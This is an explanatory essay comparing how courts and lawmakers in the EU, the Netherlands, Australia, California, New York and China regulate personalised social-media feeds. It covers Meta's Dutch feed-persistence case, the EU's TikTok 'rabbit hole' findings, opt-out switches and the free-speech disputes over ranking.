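The Amsterdam District Court ruled against Meta on 2 October 2025. It found that Meta's apps did not let people make "free and autonomous choices" about profiled recommendations, as quoted in AFP's *Meta must ease access to non-profiled timeline* (2025). The argument for keeping a user's choice in place was that users deliberately select a feed without profiling and don't decide to undo that choice when they close the app or tap another tab, so Meta had no basis for undoing it. The judge held that making people choose repeatedly caused "choice fatigue",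 infringed their autonomy and amounted to a dark pattern under Article 25.

The court ordered Meta to keep a user's choice when they moved around the app or reopened it. Meta also had to make the unprofiled option easy to reach on Facebook's home page, in the Reels sections of both apps and on Instagram's Android home page. If it did not comply within two weeks, it would owe Bits of Freedom €100,000 a day, up to €5 million.

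Meta argued that any order should lapse after the election and that the changes would take at least six to twelve months. In *Ineffective by design*, Fabbri (2026) takes the two arguments together as a sign that Meta did not intend to comply. That reading is harsh, because lawyers often make incompatible arguments. But Meta's estimate was much too long. Most Dutch users had the new design on 6 January 2026, 96 days after the ruling, although about 4% waited until at least mid-March while Meta fixed bugs.

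The court's two-week deadline was also unrealistic. On 28 October, the day before the election, the appeal court suspended the order until the end of the year. The old design was therefore still in place when the Dutch voted, even though the election was a major reason for the urgency.

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal decided the full appeal on 10 March 2026 in *Meta Ireland vs Bits of Freedom* (2026). It upheld the order and found the case still urgent after the election, because the alleged violation was continuing and concerned people's freedom to gather information. It also doubled the maximum penalty to €10 million, though Bits of Freedom had asked for €100 million. At €100,000 a day, a company that ignored the order would reach the new maximum after 100 days instead of 50, and would then owe no further penalties under the order.

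The judges rejected a smaller argument from Bits of Freedom, that Instagram users might not realise the small "v" beside "For You" opened a menu with other feeds. They thought people would recognise a common symbol for a dropdown menu. They also declined to consider the complaint that features disappear when someone selects the unprofiled feed, because Bits of Freedom had not attached a claim to it.

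The appeal ruling has less authority on persistence than the result suggests. Shortly before the hearing, Meta withdrew its objections to the finding that it had broken the DSA, so the appeal judges never examined the reasoning about choice fatigue. EDRi's *Court again rules in favour of Bits of Freedom* (2026) reports this as Meta no longer contesting the violation, but Meta told the judges that it still disagreed and would fight the point in full proceedings. In May, according to Fabbri, Bits of Freedom announced that Meta had gone to the Dutch Supreme Court, which checks whether lower courts applied the law correctly. If Meta wins there, the old design could return.

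Press reports such as Reuters' *Dutch court upholds ruling forcing Meta to offer chronological feeds* (2026) also made the ruling sound broader than it was. The order covers a "chronological or otherwise non-profiling-based" system. Dutch users can now keep a newest-first feed of the accounts they follow because that is the unprofiled option Meta provides. If Meta replaced it with a feed of popular posts, the order would require Meta to preserve users' choice of that feed instead, and Rosa would again see posts about celebrity weddings.

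The order applies only in the Netherlands. Meta maintains that the Commission and other European regulators should decide the matter, not national courts. Fabbri considers this argument legally unsound, but asks why the Commission had still not explained by July 2026 what Article 27 requires of a feed selector. If Meta published how many people use the unprofiled feed in the Netherlands and in neighbouring Belgium, where the order does not apply, anyone could see how much the resets had mattered.

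### TikTok's "addictive design"

The Commission opened formal proceedings against TikTok on 19 February 2024, according to the law firm Slaughter and May. The Commission has since issued several sets of preliminary findings, which state what it believes a company did wrong. The company can reply before any decision.

The European Commission's preliminary findings of 6 February 2026 concern infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and TikTok's highly personalised recommendations. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) argues that constant "rewards" of new content feed the urge to keep scrolling and put users' brains into "autopilot mode". The Commission's argument is close to Williams's complaint about captured attention.

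The Commission accused TikTok of failing both to assess risks adequately and to reduce them, as the DSA requires. It said TikTok's assessment had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spend on the app at night and how often people open it. To reduce the risks, it said, TikTok had relied on parental controls that demand time and skill from parents, and on screen-time tools that are easy to dismiss. The time limits in Allcott and colleagues' experiment were harder to ignore.

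The Commission wants TikTok to change the basic design of its service. It suggests disabling infinite scroll over time, adding effective breaks (including at night), and adapting the recommender system. In a statement to Gizmodo, TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" and promised to challenge them by every available means. In July the Commission made similar preliminary findings about Facebook and Instagram.

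Another set of findings against TikTok, also from July, concerns the users whose posts are injected into other people's feeds. One setting lets TikTok recommend posts by 16- and 17-year-olds to any user. The European Commission thinks TikTok should stop recommending minors' posts to others through the For You feed altogether.

### TikTok's "rabbit holes"

On 6 November 2026 the European Commission addressed TikTok's recommendations themselves. It describes the problem as a "rabbit hole" in which the more someone interacts with one kind of video, the more of that kind TikTok recommends. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* lists sadness, isolation and body image as subjects where this repetition can do harm.

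Officials say they deliberately studied videos that were legal and within TikTok's rules, as Martin reported in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* (2026). One "what I eat in a day" video is harmless, but officials think hundreds in a row can damage a vulnerable viewer. The case therefore concerns what one official called "a business model" built mainly on engagement, not the removal of content. The Commission believes no regulator has brought such a case before.

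As in February, the Commission found fault with both the assessment and the remedies. TikTok had identified some of the risks but had not analysed them properly. Isola shows that the company's 2025 report gave one set of ratings to a group of dangers, including long sessions, repeated content and comparing oneself to others, so a reader can't tell how much of the risk TikTok attributed to its recommender.

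The Commission says TikTok's remedies don't break the loop. It says the software for varying the feed leaves too much similar content, refreshing the feed helps only briefly, and the effect of tapping "not interested" fades. The Commission blames that fading on a formula that prioritizes viewing time over people's requests to see less of something.

An invented formula shows how that can happen. Suppose a video gets one point for each second Rosa is likely to watch, and loses 15 points if she has tapped "not interested" on its subject. She is likely to watch a weight-loss video for 40 seconds and a pottery video for 20. After she taps "not interested" on weight loss, that video still scores 25 and ranks above the pottery video, which scores 20. If the software ignored viewing time, her tap would put the pottery video first.

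The Commission wants TikTok to make changes of this kind. Bot Mutiny's *European Commission Preliminarily Finds TikTok's For You Feed Breaches Digital Services Act* (2026) lists the Commission's examples, which include relying more on explicit preferences, no longer using viewing time to recommend content, making the controls easier to find and use, and testing the algorithm regularly.

Dropping viewing time as a signal would be a big change for an app that can personalise the feed of someone who never taps anything. The app would have few signals left for people who rarely like or follow anything, and might show them whatever is popular instead. They would be less likely to end up in a rabbit hole, but also less likely to discover a new interest such as pottery.

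Following explicit preferences would not solve the whole problem either. The Commission's account of rabbit holes includes likes, and a lonely teenager may like every video about loneliness or ask for more of them. A feed that did exactly what this teenager asked could still do harm. The findings combine respecting people's refusals with protecting people from content they keep choosing, and these aims can conflict. Giving "not interested" more weight serves the first aim, but the second requires limits on repetition even for users who don't want them. Such limits are harder to defend in the name of autonomy, at least for adults.

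It is hard for outsiders to judge how strong the Commission's evidence is. Its investigators obtained internal TikTok documents and analysed about 20,000 videos with psychologists, psychiatrists and experts in system design. They kept their testing methods secret so that platforms could not game them. That is sensible, but it prevents other researchers from checking the work. The randomised experiments on feeds don't settle the question, because they did not test long runs of similar videos on people already in distress.

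TikTok rejected the findings as "fundamentally inaccurate" and said they distorted how its platform works. It can now examine the Commission's file and reply in writing, and the Commission will consult a board of national regulators. Both cases were still at the preliminary stage in November 2026. If the Commission confirms a breach, it can fine TikTok up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. TikTok doesn't publish its turnover, but if it is above about €167 million, the maximum fine would exceed the €10 million at stake for Meta in Amsterdam.

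The dispute could also end without a fine. In December 2025 the Commission closed another part of the same proceedings, on advertising transparency, by accepting binding commitments from TikTok. A similar deal over the For You feed could change the feed sooner than years of litigation would, but the effect would depend on what TikTok promised about viewing time.

### The Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026, five days after the rabbit-hole findings, the Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act. It would replace the EU's directive on unfair commercial practices with a regulation that applies directly in every member state, and it would cover shops as well as apps. The proposal could change a great deal, because the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, have yet to take positions.

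Article 3(3) would make clear that continuing to use a service is a "transactional decision", which European consumer law protects from deception and undue pressure. Buying a sofa is the typical case. Rosa buys nothing when she scrolls through Facebook, so without Article 3(3), a company might argue that consumer law doesn't cover whatever keeps her there. In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) describe the provision as writing down an interpretation that had already emerged, so it would settle a doubt more than create a new right.

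It would also weaken the argument that people who stay have accepted the feed, since the company may have unfairly influenced their decision to stay.

Article 17 deals with features that can encourage compulsive use, including autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling, streaks that reward daily visits, and some interactions with AI. Companies would mainly have to let users turn these features off. If Rosa turned off uninterrupted scrolling, she would get back something like Instagram's old notice that she had seen everything new. But the next batch of posts could still come entirely from strangers, since the setting doesn't change where posts come from.

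The Commission considered going further by requiring companies to disable such features by default for everyone. It rejected this partly because of the disruption to business models and consumers' experience, according to *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026). Domínguez de Olazábal, a policy adviser at EDRi, finds that hard to accept and notes that 58% of those who supported EU action on addictive design in the Commission's consultation wanted an opt-in.

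The 58% is weak evidence of what the public wants, because it leaves out everyone who opposed EU action, and people who answer such consultations are seldom typical. The worry about consumers' experience is also partly justified, because if autoplay were off by default, many people who like it would go without it simply because they never change a setting. The worry about business models is less persuasive, because a business that would suffer badly if people had to ask for uninterrupted scrolling probably depends on many users who would never ask for it.

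Domínguez de Olazábal also fears that companies will repeat what happened with cookie banners and make the controls so tiresome that people blame the law. Companies might also use the off switch as a defence against the proposal's general ban on manipulative design, but some addictive features might break that ban even if users can disable them. Domínguez de Olazábal wants the text to settle whether an off switch is a valid defence.

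Other parts of the proposal should make bad controls easier to punish. Article 10 would extend the DSA's ban on manipulative interfaces to every trader with an online interface. It comes with a blacklist of ten practices that would be unlawful in all circumstances, so regulators would no longer have to prove them unfair. The list includes fake notifications, needlessly complicated ways to refuse, and repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision. The Commission could impose fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover for infringements across the EU.

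The rules on vulnerable consumers are more contentious. The proposal would recognise that personal circumstances can make someone vulnerable, which Sibony and colleagues welcome. But the circumstances must be "of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment". Domínguez de Olazábal points out that exhaustion or loneliness can also change how people respond to commercial pressure. Someone who scrolls for three hours after a bad day might not qualify as vulnerable, even though a feed can adapt to their mood within minutes.

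Businesses could object to the timetable. The rules would apply 12 months after the law enters into force, which EU Internet Law & Policy Blog considers short for redesigning interfaces across the whole consumer internet. The Amsterdam case suggests that large platforms could meet the deadline, since Meta changed two apps for most Dutch users in about three months. A small online shop with no design team has a better case for more time.

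### The EU KIDS Act

The Commission's September 2026 proposal for a KIDS Act would stop platforms from relying solely on engagement signals to recommend content to children. According to Martin, officials told reporters that the TikTok investigation had directly inspired this rule.

The rule's effect depends heavily on the word "solely". Suppose a company took 99% of a post's score from predicted viewing time and likes, and 1% from a survey asking children what they found worthwhile. It would no longer rely solely on engagement, but its feed would hardly change. The rule's definition of engagement will also need to make clear whether a tap on "not interested" counts. A company that already uses such taps would have to add something else if they count, but might already comply if they don't.

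The rule alone would not keep strangers' posts out of a child's feed either. A platform could choose those posts based on surveys or on topics the child had picked, and still show them by default to a 12-year-old who opened the app to see what friends were doing.

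## What have Australia, the United States and China required?

On 25 November 2026, Australia's Parliament passed a law meant to let people choose what they see first whenever they open a social-media app. The government calls this choice "My Feed, My Way". It is part of a wider "digital duty of care", which requires online services to identify and reduce foreseeable risks of serious harm. US states have instead restricted personalised feeds for minors, and China has required an off switch for such feeds since 2022.

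### How Australia's law came about

Teach Us Consent, a campaign group founded by Chanel Contos, had gone further and asked for recommendations to be opt-in, according to Channel 4 News' *Should social media algorithms be opt-in?* (2026). Under its proposal, apps would open on the newest posts from followed accounts, and any separate discovery feed would show what was broadly popular. In April, the Greens announced a bill to make algorithmic feeds opt-in (*Greens to take on big tech as Government's social media ban fails*, 2026).

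Under the Australian government's draft of 8 September, platforms would have to notify new and existing users over 16, who could choose whether their default feed showed personalised recommendations or the friends and creators they follow. Anika Wells, the communications minister, said platforms would also have to "respect that choice", according to the Prime Minister of Australia. Information Age's *'Digital duty of care' to let Aussies opt out* (2026) points out that the government avoided calling this either opt-in or opt-out. The government didn't say in its announcement which feed people would get if they ignored the notification.

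The bill reached Parliament on 15 October, according to The Express Tribune's *Australia introduces digital safety bill* (2026). The opposition Coalition was against it, so the government needed the Greens' votes in the Senate. Stan (2026), in *Australia passes online safety law letting users sue big tech*, reports that the Greens won higher penalties and a right for individuals and groups to sue platforms that breach their duty of care. The Senate then passed the bill by 36 votes to 23 and the House of Representatives by 97 to 43, according to ABC News' *Australia passes online safety law, putting Big Tech at risk* (2026).

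The draft set a maximum penalty of A$109.2 million. The maximum is now that sum or 5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, according to GeekRadar's *Australia’s online safety vote puts the default social feed in users’ hands* (2026). Meta earned US$161 billion from advertising in 2024. The original maximum, about US$72 million, equals less than four hours of that revenue, while 5% of that revenue is about US$8 billion, or 18 days' worth. A court would decide the actual penalty, and Wells noted that European courts tend to impose only part of the maximum.

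The duty takes effect after a 12-month transition. Angus Taylor, the opposition leader, has promised to repeal the law if the Liberal Party wins the 2028 election, which could come only months after the new feeds are introduced.

### What the minister still has to decide

The Australian Government's *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026), as published in September, lets the minister require "user empowerment tools" through separate rules but does not itself require a choice of feed. It gives control over recommended content as an example of such a tool and does not mention a default feed. According to GeekRadar, the government is still consulting on the rules, which will specify which services must offer the choice and how the controls work.

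These rules need a better definition than the draft's, which says a service has a "recommender feature" if it can select and display material using any information it has associated with a user's account. Rosa's list of followed accounts is such information, so the definition, read literally, covers even a newest-first feed of posts from her sister, schoolmate, library and bakery. It does not cover a feed of the world's most viewed videos, because that feed needs no information about her. If the rules simply let people switch off recommender features as the draft defines them, Rosa could lose her friends' posts and still be shown the celebrity wedding.

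The government plainly intends the opposite, but its description doesn't specify the order of posts. Rintoul says in *Social media laws* that users who opt out would see posts in chronological order. In its own release, the government promises only that these users would see posts from friends and creators they follow, which would allow a platform to rank those posts by predicted engagement.

The most publicised part of the law, which covers the feed, depends on rules that Parliament had not seen when it voted. Sarah Henderson, the opposition's communications spokesperson, was therefore partly right to complain that the draft gave the minister "unfettered powers to make regulations", though "unfettered" is an overstatement because the Senate can disallow the rules. Leaving the details to rules also lets the minister change them without a new law if platforms find a way around the first version.

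### Is an on-off switch too crude?

*Australia could switch off social media algorithms under new law* (Wilkes, 2026) quotes Dali Kaafar, a cybersecurity professor at Macquarie University, calling an opt-out "the weakest version of a good idea". Kaafar argued that users would flip a switch once while the software went on learning from every tap and pause, and that the platform would keep profiling people who had opted out. Kaafar wanted the safer setting to be the default, and legal limits on what recommender systems may optimise for.

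Kaafar is right about profiling, since choosing what the feed contains doesn't stop a company from collecting data. The point about constant learning is weaker. If Rosa's choice lasts and her feed contains only followed accounts, the software can't put a stranger's clip in that feed, however much it learns about her taste in baking videos. It could still use what it learns to rank her friends' posts or make the other tabs more tempting.

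Michael Davis, a legal researcher, called the switch "cumbersome" and "relatively inflexible" in an article for the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026). He thought the general duty to manage risks could already cover recommender systems if it came with good guidelines. But the September draft protected only children from harm caused by design features such as endless feeds. It protected adults from a list of seriously harmful material and gave them whatever tools the minister required. An adult who kept the recommended feed would therefore have gained little from the law's focus on design. The final law goes somewhat further by requiring platforms to include addictive design in their risk assessments.

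The main argument for an opt-in is that users tend to keep the default setting. Rashina Hoda, a software-engineering professor at Monash University, told Pearlman that social media leaves many users as passive consumers, and wanted an education campaign and an independent body to oversee the switch. Others doubt that many people want an opt-in. In a 2025 survey of more than 6,000 people across six countries, only a fifth said they would turn off personalised recommendations. Lisa Harrison of Flinders University, who cited the survey in eNCA's *Amusing or addictive?* (2026), added that those who do opt out will find their new feed "quieter".

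How much low uptake matters depends on the law's purpose. A switch that one user in five wants is worthwhile if the aim is to give people a say, since the others lose nothing, but if the aim is to reduce harm across the population, it will do little for people who never use it. Supporters sometimes promise both choice and protection. Brooke Nickel, a public-health researcher at the University of Sydney, welcomed the switch in Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION* (2026) as a protection against misleading health claims. It may protect someone who follows reliable accounts, but in the 2020 experiment on Facebook, people with a chronological feed saw more from untrustworthy sources.

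The Australian Chamber of Commerce and Industry raised a different concern in September, saying that many small firms rely on social media to find their first customers. A new bakery with no followers can't reach people who see only accounts they follow, unless they search for it or a friend mentions it. This is a real drawback of letting people refuse strangers' posts, though "no junk mail" signs have much the same one.

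David Brat, the US ambassador, said that vaguely defined harms and large penalties would push platforms to censor lawful speech. Taylor called the law a "blank check for political censorship". These objections apply much more to the general duty than to the choice of feed. If a platform lets Rosa leave strangers' posts out of her feed, those posts stay up for everyone else.

### "Addictive feeds" in California and New York

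California's SB 976 and New York's SAFE for Kids Act, both from 2024, prohibit companies from giving anyone under 18 an "addictive feed" without a parent's consent. Neither law restricts the feeds that companies can offer adults.

The two definitions are very similar. A feed is addictive if it recommends, selects or prioritises several users' posts based on information about the user or the user's device. Both laws make exceptions, including for searches and for posts from accounts the user has chosen to follow. But the exception for followed accounts doesn't let the company use other personal information, such as the user's past likes, to rank those posts.

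Suppose Rosa's nephew is 15, lives in California and follows a few relatives. An app may show him their posts with the newest first. It may also show him the most viewed videos in the world, however hard they are to stop watching. But it needs a parent's consent to move his mother's photo to the top because he usually likes her posts. Despite the name, the definition covers personalised feeds whether or not they are addictive. This makes it easier to enforce, because a regulator can check what data a feed uses without proving that a child is hooked.

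Under both laws, the parent controls the setting and the minor has no say. Supporters can reply that the usual argument for letting people choose assumes they can judge what is good for them, which a 12-year-old often can't. This reply is less convincing for someone who is 17 and a half.

SB 976 has so far applied only when a company actually knows that a user is a minor. From 1 January 2027, the Act is due to require companies to take reasonable steps to establish that someone is an adult before showing them a personalised feed. Adults may then have to show their age to keep the feed they have now. New York's attorney general, Letitia James, published proposed rules in September 2025, and the state's feed restrictions take effect 180 days after the final rules.

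### Is ranking a form of speech?

The First Amendment to the US Constitution prevents the government from "abridging the freedom of speech". If a company is speaking when it ranks posts, a state needs a good justification for interfering. States have much more freedom to regulate ranking if it is only a way of operating a product.

The Supreme Court came close to this question in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), which concerned Texas and Florida laws that limited platforms' power to remove or demote posts. NetChoice is a trade group whose members include Meta and Google. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the majority, treated a platform that compiles other people's posts and excludes some under its own standards much like a newspaper editor choosing what to print. The court still sent both cases back because the lower courts had not considered everything the laws covered.

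In a footnote, the Court in *Moody* declined to address feeds whose algorithms "respond solely to how users act online". Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote separately that an algorithm that only gives people what it predicts they will like may not express anything of the company's own. Ranking by engagement largely fits Barrett's description, so both sides can cite the case.

Companies can argue that the formula expresses a judgement. When Twitter gave a reply 27 times the weight of a like, people at the company had decided that conversation mattered more than approval. A state can answer that this judgement was about behaviour, not the content of any post, and that nobody at Twitter chose to tell Rosa that home bakers are show-offs.

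The word "solely" makes the footnote hard to apply, because nearly every large feed combines predicted reactions with independent content standards. X, for example, scores posts by predicted reactions but also checks them for spam and violence, which are standards of the kind the majority protected. A court could treat the two separately and let a state restrict the use of personal data while leaving a company free to enforce its content rules. SB 976 is written to do roughly this, since it doesn't stop a platform from removing or demoting a post because of its content.

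A company that successfully argues that its feed is speech may also make it easier for users to sue over what the feed recommends. Section 230, a federal law from 1996, generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a federal appeals court considered the death of a ten-year-old girl who had tried a choking challenge after TikTok recommended a video of it. The judges reasoned that if TikTok's recommendations are its own speech, as *Moody* suggests, Section 230 does not shield the company from liability for them.

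NetChoice sued in 2024 to stop SB 976. That December, Edward Davila, a federal judge in California, blocked the law's limits on notifications but not its restrictions on feeds. Judges then put the feed restrictions on hold while NetChoice appealed. In September 2025 the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit largely agreed with Davila, though it blocked a separate rule that would have hidden the number of likes from minors by default.

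The Ninth Circuit held that whether a feed's algorithm is expressive depends on how it works. NetChoice couldn't settle that for all its members at once, because their algorithms differ. It also hadn't shown that the restrictions were unconstitutional in enough cases to strike them down entirely. The court did not rule on the duty to check ages, because it had not yet taken effect. California therefore won without a ruling that feeds are not speech. Google, Meta and TikTok filed separate lawsuits that November. In those cases, judges can examine each company's software, but the companies must also explain what their feeds are supposed to express.

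### The Los Angeles verdict

Users have tried to avoid the dispute about speech by suing over how apps are built. A 20-year-old woman, known in court as K.G.M., brought the first such case to produce a verdict against Meta and Google. She said that Instagram and YouTube had hooked her in childhood. *欧盟围堵算法成瘾* ("The EU closes in on algorithmic addiction") (张, 2026) reports that the court heard she had spent up to 16 hours a day on social media as a teenager. She testified that beauty filters and recommended posts made her more insecure about her face and body. She developed body dysmorphia and depression, and at one point became suicidal.

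Her lawyers blamed the companies' designs instead of any particular post. They showed the jury an internal Meta document from 2015 that discussed using teenagers' psychological weaknesses to keep more of them on its apps. Judge Carolyn Kuhl, who oversees many similar claims in California, had ruled in 2023 that users could sue for negligence over features that might cause harm regardless of what other people posted. On that reasoning, neither Section 230 nor the First Amendment barred such claims.

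In March 2026 the jury found that both companies had been negligent in designing or running their platforms, that this negligence was a substantial factor in harming K.G.M., and that they had failed to warn users adequately. It awarded her $6 million, half as compensation and half as punitive damages. Meta's share was 70% and Google's was 30%.

K.G.M. complained about several features together, including filters and endless scrolling, so the verdict doesn't establish that recommending strangers' posts is negligent in itself, or how much of the harm the jury attributed to recommendations. A feed's design is also hard to separate from its contents. Endless scrolling would hook nobody if there were nothing to see, and K.G.M.'s testimony was partly about what the recommended posts showed. Companies can use this on appeal to argue that claims about design are really claims about speech.

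The award was tiny for companies of this size, and it didn't require them to change anything. It matters because many other people have similar claims. In August, Meta agreed to settle US states' claims that Facebook and Instagram had harmed children. Information Age's *Digital Duty of Care could cost Big Tech billions* (2026) puts the settlement at US$18 billion, 3,000 times K.G.M.'s award. Her verdict had shown Meta what a jury might do, but it did not produce the settlement by itself, because the states had brought their own cases.

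Clay Calvert, a media-law expert at the American Enterprise Institute, said a series of similar verdicts would force companies to rethink how they design platforms and deliver content, 张 reports. Lawsuits leave companies to decide what to change, so a company might give teenagers a following feed by default or just add a warning and a time limit. SB 976 gives companies more guidance than a jury's finding that they did too little for one person, because it specifies what they may not do.

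### China's off switch

Chinese users had a legal right to refuse personalised recommendations before Europeans or Australians did. The rules on algorithmic recommendation, which the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) issued with three other government bodies, took effect on 1 March 2022. Article 17 requires companies to offer either an option that doesn't target users' personal characteristics or a convenient way to switch recommendation off. If a user switches it off, the company must stop recommending at once. Users must also be able to select or delete the labels the software uses to describe them.

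Unlike the American laws, the right covers adults. But it leaves the personalised feed as the default and does not entitle anyone to a feed of the accounts they follow. If Rosa refused the personalised feed, an app similar to TikTok could show her whatever is most popular.

Other articles are based less on what users want. Article 8 forbids algorithms that lead users into addiction or excessive spending. Under Article 11, companies must promote information that fits "mainstream" values in prominent places, such as the first screen and lists of trending topics. Someone who turns off personalisation may therefore see posts picked partly to please the state instead of posts picked to hold their attention. On most accounts of autonomy, that is no improvement, even if the new feed is easier to stop using.

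The rules carry small fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (at most about US$14,000), but officials can also suspend a service's updates. China's 2021 privacy law, which contains a similar right to refuse, allows fines of up to 5% of annual turnover for serious violations.

Enforcement has relied heavily on campaigns. In November 2024 the CAC and other bodies began one against several problems with algorithms, including "information cocoons", the Chinese term for feeds that repeat the same kind of content. Officials told platforms to vary their recommendations, stop forcing users to pick interest labels and provide proper "not interested" buttons. This suggests that regulators thought two and a half years of off switches had not solved the problem. The rules do not require companies to publish how many people use the switch, so outsiders can't easily tell whether users ignore it, can't find it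 or prefer the personalised feed.

### The regimes compared

The table includes the EU's rule for the largest platforms, Article 38 of the Digital Services Act.

| Regime | Who is protected | What is switched off | What users get if they do nothing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Australia | Users over 16 | Personalised recommendations in the default feed | Depends on the minister's rules |
| California and New York | Under-18s | Use of personal information to pick or order posts | No personalised feed, unless a parent consents |
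| China | All users | Targeting by personal characteristics, or recommendation altogether | A personalised feed |
| European Union | All users | Profiling | Usually a profiled feed |

Since December 2025, Australia has barred children under 16 from having accounts on the main social media platforms. The Australian Government's *social media minimum age update targets harmful tools* describes rules that now define those platforms partly by their recommender systems. Australia therefore keeps younger teenagers off services with such feeds, while California and New York let them use these services with a different feed.

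The laws that change the default protect only minors, and those that cover adults mostly leave it unchanged, so adults who never open the settings benefit least. The difference is partly political, since voters and judges accept limits on children's choices more readily than limits on their own.

Only Australia's plan is mainly about whose posts people see. A feed of globally popular videos would satisfy the Chinese and European rules, and a Californian teenager could see one without asking a parent. These laws would therefore not help Rosa if she objected to strangers' posts however they were chosen. The Australian plan would help her, provided the minister's rules say clearly that a user who refuses recommendations sees only posts from accounts they follow.

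A company could probably meet all of these requirements with a single newest-first feed of followed accounts that stays selected until the user changes it and is the default for minors in California and New York. Facebook's Following view already comes close. In the Netherlands, where a court required the user's choice of feed to persist, Meta has built most of what that view lacks.
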